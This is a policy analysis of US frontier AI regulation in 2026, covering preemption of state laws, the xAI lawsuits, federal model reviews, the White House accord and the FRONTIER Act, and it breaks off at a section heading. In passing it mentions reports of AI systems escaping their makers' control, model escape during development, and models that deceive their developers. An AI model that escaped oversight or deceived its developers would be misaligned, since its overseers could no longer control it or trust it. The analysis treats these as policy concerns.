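By late November, the House bill closest to the industry's aim was being rewritten as a federal floor, a minimum standard that states could exceed, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Democrats had also won both chambers in the midterm elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A moratorium on state AI laws that imposes no federal duties now has very little chance of passing before 2029, although a narrower deal that preempts state laws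 in exchange for a real federal standard remains possible.

### The case for a single national rule

The best argument for uniformity is that developers sell the same model everywhere, so one large state's rule can affect people in the other 49 who had no vote on it. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* warns that a few states could set national standards this way. It asks for temporary preemption while Congress works out a lasting framework.

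Small companies also complain that a startup cannot follow 50 legislatures the way a company with thousands of lawyers can, so 50 sets of rules might protect the largest developers from competition. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories that no state can match, which matters when the risk is a biological weapon or an attack on the power grid.

A federal law could be defended on safety grounds alone, because a developer that trains a model in Texas and sells nothing may escape all three state laws but could not escape a federal one without leaving the country.

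These are all arguments for a federal standard, not for removing state law before one exists. Supporters of a pause can reply that state laws become harder to displace the longer they stay in force. However, a pause would give the industry most of what it wants from Congress, and so less reason to accept federal duties later.

### Where the $600 billion comes from

The most widely quoted figure for the cost of state laws comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), he had put the benefit at up to $269 billion.

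| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain for workers using AI | 25% | 15% |
| Increase in AI adoption due to preemption | 20% | 20% |
| Saving on $1.3 trillion of federal contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Added GDP over ten years | $1.2 trillion | About $3.2 trillion |
| Share of GDP that goes to federal revenue | 17% | 17.3% |
| Added federal revenue | $204 billion | $561 billion |
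| Total | $269 billion | $600 billion |

Wagener calculates the contract saving by assuming that AI makes workers 15 percent more productive and that preemption raises adoption by 20 percent. Productivity then rises by 3 percent, and 3 percent of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion. Wagener gives no evidence for the 20 percent figure.

The tax revenue, which makes up over 90 percent of the total, has a worse problem. Wagener took the Penn Wharton Budget Model's forecast that AI will raise US GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and credited the entire gain to preemption. This amounts to assuming that AI would add nothing to the economy for ten years if the states kept their laws, but Wagener writes only that adoption would "slow significantly."

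If preemption raised the gain from AI by 20 percent, the figure Wagener uses for contracts, it would bring in about $112 billion in revenue instead of $561 billion, and the total would fall to about $151 billion. The 20 percent figure is itself unsupported. Neither the May estimate nor the November one includes the cost of complying with any actual state law, so the total more than doubled between them without any new information about what the laws cost.

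CCIA also counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 had become law, but these totals show almost nothing about the burden on frontier developers. CCIA does not break them down by subject, and they come from National Conference of State Legislatures data updated on July 10, 2025, before any of the three frontier statutes became law. National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026) treats those three as a small category separate from the many state laws on chatbots, deepfakes and digital copies of performers.

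In a second estimate, for the Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw applied the projected effects of Colorado's discrimination law to the whole country. One version gives a loss of 92,000 jobs, and another gives a loss of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of GDP by 2030. Colorado repealed the law before it took effect, so nobody can check the projection against actual results. The law also covered thousands of ordinary businesses that use AI in hiring, lending and similar decisions, whereas the frontier laws cover a few developers.

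There seems to be no independent estimate of what the patchwork of state laws costs, and critics of preemption have not supplied one. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, a reply to two writers who favor preemption, calls the costs modest and criticizes the other side for not estimating them, but gives no figure of its own. Its better argument is that Congress was choosing between state laws and almost no lasting federal law, so the benefits of a coherent national standard were not really on offer. It adds that China regulates AI nationally far more than the United States does and has still caught up.

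The argument about cost looks weak for frontier safety. CCIA imagines a company that has to certify one model for California and another for New York, but under the frontier statutes a company can use the same model and largely the same documents in both states. The argument could become much stronger if states began to require different tests or different safeguards inside the model.

### Why an executive order cannot preempt state law

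An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials and does not bind state legislatures or private companies. Congress can preempt state law by statute, and an agency can sometimes do so by regulation if Congress has given it the power. Bullock notes that the order contains no claim to preempt state law. The administration therefore had to rely on agencies, grant conditions and lawsuits.

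The FTC's attempt shows how far an agency has to stretch existing law to override a state's. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. The administration argues that a state law against discriminatory results may force a developer to replace a truthful answer with a false one, which would deceive customers. The developer could not then obey both laws, so the federal law would override the state's. The FTC's July 2026 proposal described Colorado's law as "impliedly preempted" to the extent of such a conflict (FTC, 2026).

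Colorado had already replaced that law in May. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* says that even the original never expressly required companies to build in ideological bias, only to take measures against discrimination. A policy statement also gives only the agency's opinion of the law, and courts are free to disagree. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) says the FTC is mainly targeting companies that steer their systems' answers toward undisclosed goals. None of this applies to SB 53 or its copies, which do not regulate what a developer's model should say.

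### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states. Courts have long read this as an implied limit on the states, even where Congress has not acted. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause. Trump's order lists it first among the grounds for suing states.

In *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), one of the two Supreme Court cases that matter most here, the Court struck down an Arizona rule requiring cantaloupes grown in the state to be packed there. The rule did not openly favor local business over outsiders, so the Court weighed its effects. Under the *Pike* test, such a law stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The Arizona rule's only local benefit was to the reputation and income of the state's growers.

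In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), pork producers challenged a California law against selling meat from tightly confined pigs. They lost, even though most of the farms were in other states. As Bullock reads the majority opinion, a state law is generally safe unless it deliberately discriminates against out-of-state businesses. But the Court did not overrule *Pike*, so companies can still argue that a state law's burden is excessive.

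The frontier laws do not discriminate, since a developer in San Francisco has the same duties as one in Austin. The remaining test is *Pike*, under which a court would weigh the cost of writing a framework, publishing it and reporting serious incidents against some hard-to-measure reduction in the risk of a disaster. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in 2025 that laws like the RAISE Act burden the whole country and are unlikely to make anyone much safer. Bullock, who expects the frontier laws to survive, answers that this is a policy judgment, which courts usually leave to legislatures, and that in *Pike* the Court distinguished safety laws from the packing rule.

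That prediction seems right for laws about documents. It is less certain for a state rule that would force a developer to retrain a model or hold back its release, because the developer could hardly comply in only one state. California's plan of November 2026 raises this problem. Congress could settle the matter either way, since it can authorize or forbid state laws that burden interstate commerce.

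### xAI against Colorado

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 (SB24-205) was the first broad state law on AI. It required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring and medical treatment. On April 9, 2026, xAI, which makes the Grok models, asked a federal court to block the law before it took effect on June 30. The National Law Review (2026) sets out its four claims:

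- the law would force xAI to change what Grok says, in violation of the First Amendment;
- it would regulate conduct outside Colorado and fail the *Pike* test, because xAI might have to retrain Grok for the whole country;
- its key terms were too vague;
- it allowed discrimination meant to increase diversity, in violation of the Equal Protection Clause.

The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* called this the administration's first move in court against a state AI law. The department raised only an equal protection claim, arguing that companies would have to treat people differently by race or sex to avoid liability for statistical disparities, and that the law's exception for diversity openly permitted such treatment. It did not join xAI's Commerce Clause claim, although the president's order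 had put that argument first.

No court ruled on any of this. Colorado agreed to delay enforcement while its legislature reconsidered the law, and on May 14 Governor Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) reports that the new law drops the duty of care, the risk management programs and the yearly impact assessments. From January 1, 2027, companies must instead tell people when an automated system influences an important decision, explain an unfavorable result and offer a human review.

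Colorado's leaders had wanted changes for a long time, so this was not simply a victory for the federal campaign. xAI (2026) notes in its own complaint that Polis and others, including the state's attorney general, had asked for a delay in May 2025, well before the order and the suit. The litigation probably sped up a retreat that had already begun.

The suit is still open. Colorado adopted final rules for the new law in November 2026, and xAI then had 28 days to ask for an injunction and amend its complaint, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). The attorney general cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on such a request.

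The equal protection claims are irrelevant to the frontier laws, which do not require anyone to weigh race or sex. The *Pike* claim could have mattered, but a court would now have to decide it on a milder statute. Colorado's experience still shows states that a company can win a long delay, and even a rewritten law, without a judge finding anything wrong with the original.

### xAI against California

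The case more relevant to frontier safety is xAI's challenge to California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013). Like SB 53, AB 2013 is a disclosure law, and it requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect, and called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime," according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

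The First Amendment protects people and companies from being forced to speak as well as from censorship. Courts are more lenient when the government makes a business disclose plain facts about its product, such as the ingredients in a food. They are stricter when a law makes a company express an opinion or take sides in a controversy. How closely a court examines a transparency law therefore depends largely on which kind of statement the law requires. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) notes that xAI also brought claims under the Fifth Amendment, which limits the taking of private property, and the Fourteenth.

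On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case went on, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reported. The judge found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) stresses that he ruled only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for early relief, and did not rule that the law is constitutional.

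xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" in its brief, according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California answered that the law serves an important public interest in transparency. It had support from an organization that usually sides with speakers against the government. In Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, the institute argues that governments should have substantial room to require accurate information about commercial products.

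Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges seemed skeptical of xAI at the November 18 hearing and cited recent Ninth Circuit decisions in favor of disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Judges' questions at a hearing are an imperfect guide to their votes. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

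If California wins, SB 53 will be safer, though not completely safe. In some ways it is easier to defend than AB 2013. Developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish, which weakens any claim that the state is taking their property, and incident reports go to the government rather than the public. But SB 53 is harder to defend in another way, because a safety framework has to explain which capabilities a company would consider dangerous and what it would do about them, while a summary of training data is a list of facts. A developer that thinks the idea of catastrophic risk is mistaken could say that the state is making it endorse a view it rejects. California could reply that each company writes its own framework and may state whatever view it holds.

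Illinois's audit requirement may be more open to legal challenge, because a developer will have to publish an outsider's criticism of its conduct. It helps Illinois's case that companies already publish auditors' opinions on their accounts, but those audits follow settled standards, which AI safety lacks.

A Ninth Circuit decision will bind federal courts in California but not those in New York or Illinois. Still, the three states' statutes share so much wording that a company could take an argument that succeeded against one and use it against the others with little change.

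## Federal oversight by agreement: model reviews and the White House accord

The Trump administration fought state AI laws without a federal law to replace them, but it still oversaw frontier models. During 2026, it tested models before release, asked developers for early access, issued an order that led Anthropic to shut off two models for over two weeks, and signed a safety accord with six companies. Congress passed no new law for these actions, and only the order to Anthropic clearly carried legal penalties.

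### Testing by the Commerce Department

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models under agreements with their developers. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI when it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026 (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026). The tests cover a model's capabilities and what they mean for national security, according to CSIS. The office began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, so this kind of voluntary testing has already continued through one change of administration.

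Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports, however, that the office has a budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent head. One director served for a few days in April, and the next for a few months. The office has also stopped publishing its reports on model safety, and in August Congress started asking why. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the office tests, has asked policymakers to increase the office's funding.

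Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff now report informally to the White House. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings to suit the industry, while others think a closer link to the president could bring the office money and attention. CAISI has no known power to stop a release. Without published reports, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer changed anything after a test.

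### The June order and its unpublished framework

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software flaws without human help. CSIS quotes Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, as saying the administration was considering an order under which such models would be released only after being "proven safe". The order Trump signed on June 2 was much milder. It also shortened the review period to 30 days, from 90 in an earlier draft, according to IAPP.

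The text, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out a process with three steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
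3. The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

The order expressly does not authorize any mandatory license or approval for new models. A developer can decline to take part without breaking it.

Officials finished the detailed framework by the start of August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open-weight models. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who used it.

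Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models close to release instead of early versions. That makes the tests more realistic. But a nearly finished model has probably been running inside the company for some time, so the review would come too late to prevent an escape during development.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that went to the White House on August 4 to discuss the framework. Those present agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026), but uninvited companies could not read it. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who could see reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the program works.

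### The export-control letter to Anthropic

Ten days after the June order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it needs an export license for a particular item. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a license for any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, including transfers to foreign persons anywhere in the world, even its own employees.

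Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the letter and suspended public access worldwide, according to the *Complaint* (2026) by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that later sued over the government's reviews. The license requirement was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic presumably could not sort its users by nationality in that time.

Lutnick relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which govern sensitive goods and technology. Under their "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it. An essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that the rule fits badly here. The letter controlled the models themselves, but ordinary users receive a model's output. Future outputs do not exist yet, and Commerce's export bureau has said that potential access alone is not a release. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown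 Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented.

The government first restored Mythos access to a limited group of trusted partners, whom it did not name. On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the letter entirely, ending what Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) called an 18-day standoff. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the risks that a controlled item reaches the wrong people.

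The letter may have made the voluntary reviews harder to refuse. In late June, OpenAI agreed to limit its forthcoming models to partners the government had vetted, at the government's request and without any public order, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). OpenAI might have agreed without the letter, but it had just seen what could happen to a competitor. A legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that the June order could be nearly mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

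### The White House accord

On September 29, after alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, was not among them. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control:

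- internal controls that monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from hacking or getting into systems they should not;
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work and fixes problems;
- an independent outside auditor who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that hears from both the team and the auditor.

Trump called the accord morally binding, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The accord itself says only that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time". The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring warns could raise antitrust concerns.

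On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It is separate from the Justice Department's similarly named task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report is due around the beginning of February 2027.

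The accord had no deadlines until the force met the six companies on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed. By December 31, 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House said each company will also "aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance (CNA, 2026). There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

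These auditors will start a year before the ones Illinois requires. But Illinois requires developers to give the auditor unredacted documents and publish a redacted report, and the December commitments require neither. The companies also write their own minimum standards, so an auditor may be checking a company against very low standards.

The Associated Press reported that the administration had not said by November how it would monitor compliance. A company that missed a deadline but claimed to have met it might face an FTC case for deceiving the public. If it admitted missing the deadline, it would risk bad publicity and the president's displeasure, which is a real threat after the June letter.

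| | CAISI agreements | June order and framework | Export-control letter | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Five developers | Developers of covered closed models that choose to take part | Anthropic | Six signatories |
| Penalty for a breach | None known | None in the order | Civil or criminal penalties under export law | None in the accord |
| What the public can see | No recent test reports | The order, but not the framework | The withdrawal; the government did not publish the letter when it was issued | The commitments and dates; no duty to publish audits |
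| Could a later administration drop it? | Yes | Yes | Commerce already has | Yes, and the companies could too |

### The suit over the unpublished rules

In August, Protect Democracy requested the framework from four federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, and it sued them on September 1. Its complaint describes a "secret de facto regulatory regime" that rests on unknown legal authority. The group also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a federal clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate the repair of software flaws. It says it wants only the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of the companies taking part and the rules for choosing trusted partners, not the classified benchmark.

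In September, the two sides reached an agreement on the request, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Its letter of October 30 withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) went through the list:

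- the seven-page framework, dated July 31;
- a draft executive order from May, which the government offers as its record of the legal authority for the programs;
- 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model before release.

The government says that disclosure could gravely damage national security and the partner lists come from companies' confidential customer lists. The national security exemption applies only to classified information, but in August a White House official reportedly described the framework as unclassified. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions as of early November.

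The suit can force disclosure but cannot end the reviews, and the letter does not resolve whether they amount to regulation. The answer depends on whether a company can really refuse. If it can, the president needs little legal authority to ask for access. If a refusal would bring another export letter, the government is in effect running a licensing system that the June order expressly does not authorize. It is hard to know which is true, because there seems to be no public example yet of a company refusing. The emails show that the reviews are more than a plan, since the government has been clearing partners for early access.

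### Speed, knowledge and coverage

Informal review has been much faster than legislation. Officials wrote the framework in two months, and Anthropic shut off its models within 90 minutes of an order, while Illinois's audits will not begin until 2028. A delay of even a few months matters when a new model can find flaws in widely used software.

The federal government may also be better informed than any state. The NSA knows a great deal about how attackers work, and a developer may be more willing to give an unreleased model to officials who cannot fine it for what they find. But much of the federal government's knowledge is about hacking. CAISI is small for the job of assessing risks beyond hacking, and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. Secrecy also makes the government's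 knowledge less useful. Protect Democracy points out that outside evaluators cannot tell whether the federal review looks for the failures they are studying.

The bigger problem is that the least careful developers, who matter most for weakest-link risks, have little reason to volunteer. The Texas company that keeps its model for its own research already largely escapes the three state laws, and it could also decline every federal review. An export letter could keep foreigners away from the model but would not make the company's American staff run it safely. For this company, the national level is the weak link. The federal gap matters less for large developers that sell their models across the country, because the state laws apply to them whatever the federal government does.

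The secrecy also makes it hard for other governments to fit their rules to the federal ones. California, for example, can hardly use its equivalence clause to designate a federal document it is not allowed to read. Josh Becker, a California state senator, filed a declaration supporting the suit, and Protect Democracy argued that state legislators were voting on AI standards without seeing the federal framework. Axios reported that foreign governments do not know whether they could qualify as trusted partners.

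Even the voluntary programs need some help from Congress. GOLD EAGLE relies on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. That law lapsed for about six weeks in 2025, and a senior official admitted that the clearinghouse would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. The accord leaves further legislation for later, but Congress is already considering the FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring says includes many of the accord's principles.

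## The FRONTIER Act and the change from a federal ceiling to a federal floor

The main frontier safety bill in Congress went through three versions in under six months. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. They introduced its frontier safety rules on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Trahan announced a revision on November 19, after Democrats had won the midterm elections. The June draft would have stopped states from regulating how companies build models, while the November revision would let states set stricter requirements than the federal ones.

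Trahan published the November changes as a section-by-section summary, and Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that she had not yet released the full text. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the revision as the least prescriptive of three current bills, with no binding federal safety standard.

| | June draft | July bill | November revision |
|---|---|---|---|
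| Main duties | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | Framework, transparency reports, yearly compliance audit, incident reports within 72 hours | Evaluations of advanced models; no binding safety standard |
| Enforcer | CAISI; federal and state attorneys general | New under secretary of commerce for AI security; federal and state attorneys general | New regulator in the Commerce Department, with power to block dangerous models |
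| Independent verification organizations | Check large developers' compliance and precautions every six months | Assess the precautions of very large developers at least every six months | Carry out the evaluations |
| State law | No laws "specifically regulating the development" of models for three years | No "new substantive obligations" on developers in three subjects, with no end date | More protective laws survive; weaker ones give way |

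### Development and deployment in the June draft

The June draft borrowed most of its frontier safety rules from the three state statutes. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft defined a critical safety incident more widely than the states did, because it did not require injury or damage, but left out models that deceive their developers. The draft would also have given CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Each year's share would be about ten times the office's present annual budget.

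In return, states would have lost their power over model development for three years. They would have kept their general laws and their rules on deployment, meaning how companies offer a finished system and how people use it. The federal duties and the freeze on state laws would have expired together after three years unless Congress renewed them.

A company trains a model once for the whole country, but people use it in each state's schools, hospitals and workplaces. The policy writer Dean Ball made the same division in his own draft statute, which would set one national rule for developers and leave the regulation of uses to the states. The division fits safety poorly because a model could escape or be stolen before it is deployed.

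The distinction between regulating development and regulating deployment is also hard to apply when a problem in a finished product comes from training. Suppose a chatbot encourages users' suicidal thoughts because its training rewarded it for agreeing with people. The June draft would probably have allowed a state to ban companies from offering the chatbot, since that is a rule on deployment, but it would have blocked the state from ordering developers to retrain the model.

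But the ban may have the same effect as the order. If filtering the chatbot's replies works, the company can obey the ban without changing the model. If filtering fails, the company has to retrain the model or leave the state, and it could argue in court that the state was in effect regulating development. The state's best reply would be that its law does not "specifically" regulate development, because it contains no mention of training.

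DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* expected chatbot laws to be unaffected. The Future of Privacy Forum was less sure about laws that require changes to a model's training, testing or design. A legislature could probably have protected its law by describing only the harm it wanted to prevent, but then it could not have required tests before release and would have had to wait for the harm to appear.

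In a June 16 letter, 203 state legislators from 42 states predicted that the industry would exploit this uncertainty and "weaponize" the clause in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The signers included Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own frontier safety bill failed in February after the White House opposed it. Trahan's office acknowledged that the freeze would affect some laws that have little to do with catastrophes. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that these included parts of a California law on watermarks for AI content and AB 2013, the training-data law that xAI is fighting in court.

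Industry groups such as the Business Software Alliance backed the draft, while the AFL-CIO and Public Citizen objected to its preemption clause (Hendrix 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), the lawyer Charlie Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it net-negative because it would displace so much state law.

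### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) drops the states' $500 million revenue threshold and covers every company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It adds duties based on the company's revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Transparency report with each new model; report of critical safety incidents |
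| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework; yearly compliance audit; registration; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by an independent verification organization |

The spending test would cover most well-funded startups that fall below the states' revenue threshold. A startup with almost no revenue could still avoid writing a framework, but if it hid an incident it could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day, as could any other frontier developer. The bill also requires developers to report losing control of a model even if nobody is hurt, and it restores the clause on deception.

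One weakness is that the under secretary may raise the thresholds but not lower them. Training methods keep getting more efficient, so developers will probably be able to build equally dangerous models with less computing power. The under secretary could not extend the law to those models without a new act of Congress.

The bill also gives the secretary of commerce emergency powers over any model whose development, deployment or internal use presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order can last up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it on a new finding. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully violates an order can go to prison for up to ten years.

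No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This would have limited actions like the export-control letter that shut down two of Anthropic's models in June, though perhaps not by much, because officials could still claim a different reason, such as keeping a model away from foreign adversaries.

### Licensing the verifiers

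An independent verification organization is a private body with a government license to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough. Its review goes further than Illinois's audit, which only checks whether a company follows its own framework. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a proponent at Fathom, which developed the idea, compares this review to an independent crash test and says the state laws leave developers "grading their own homework".

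To get a license under the July bill, an organization would have to give the under secretary a plan of its tests and methods and show that it is independent of the AI industry. It would lose the license if it ignored its plan, if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified were inadequately protected. In the last case, it could keep the license by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix, but the developer had failed to make it.

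An assessment would work like this:

1. The organization sends its report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the organization how it will fix any problems.
3. The organization has seven days to give an opinion on whether the fixes are enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends its response and that opinion to the under secretary, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.
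5. If the organization finds an imminent catastrophic risk at any point, it must refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

The organization cannot stop a release itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the bill lets the developer of a seriously threatening model decide whether to release it. The emergency power is an exception, but it applies only to imminent risks.

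The bill's test for whether precautions are good enough is also quite permissive. Precautions must ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. On the simplest reading, a model passes if its expected benefits exceed the expected cost of a disaster. A 1 percent chance of a $1 trillion disaster has an expected cost of $10 billion, so a model with $50 billion in expected benefits would pass. Many people would refuse that bet, particularly if the developer stood to collect much of the $50 billion while others bore the loss.

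The developer also chooses and pays its verifier, which may make verifiers reluctant to report problems. Fathom's Andrew Freedman, quoted by Capitol Releases, expects competition between verifiers to work because they will be accountable for real-world outcomes. But the bill makes them immune from lawsuits over catastrophes except in cases of willful misconduct, so the main way to hold them accountable would be to revoke their licenses, which an under secretary would have to be willing to do.

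### Section 9(b) of the July bill

Section 9(b) forbids states to "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. This clause is much narrower than the June freeze, but it is permanent, while the freeze would have lasted three years. The consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the draft, endorsed the July bill after its scope was narrowed, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*.

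Readers disagree about what "new" means in the clause. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank that supports the bill, describes the clause as overriding new state laws. California, New York and Illinois could then keep their statutes but not strengthen them. Saxena reports that Trahan's office instead said the bill would federalize the three states' laws. The word "enforce" supports the office's reading, since states can enforce only laws they already have. Under that reading, "new" would mean anything beyond the federal duties.

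Section 9(b) applies to any company that builds an AI model, but the federal duties apply only above 10^26 operations. A state therefore could not require a developer just below that threshold to disclose its catastrophic risks, and federal law would not require it either. For developers below the threshold, section 9(b) is a ceiling without a federal standard, which is the worst arrangement in the three-state illustration.

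All three subjects concern information and checking. Read literally, the clause would let a state order a developer to install a shutdown mechanism, but not to hire an outsider to confirm that it works. It would also permit an order to retrain the dangerous chatbot. The bill expressly protects state laws that shield minors from AI harms.

A court might not read it so literally. Another clause preserves state rules on the use of AI only if they put no obligations on developers about training, evaluation or release. A company could cite that clause against a retraining order that protects adults. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that drafting problems like these could extend the preemption to laws protecting patients and consumers.

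### What floor preemption changes

Under the July bill, a developer subject to the federal duties would have to meet the federal standard in the three subjects, even if its state wanted a different one. Trahan's revision would let the state set a higher standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) quotes the summary's stated aim, "to create a federal floor".

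If the revision keeps the July duties, the federal 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would replace California's 15-day deadline. A state could still require reports within 24 hours, or outside tests before every release. Companies would also benefit, because they would no longer have to follow state rules weaker than the federal ones.

Two laws will be harder to compare when each is stricter in a different way. Suppose a state requires reports within 24 hours but only after someone has been injured, while the federal law allows 72 hours but covers every loss of control. The final text needs to specify whether courts should compare single provisions or whole laws. Otherwise, developers could challenge almost any state law that differs from the federal one.

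### Approval before release

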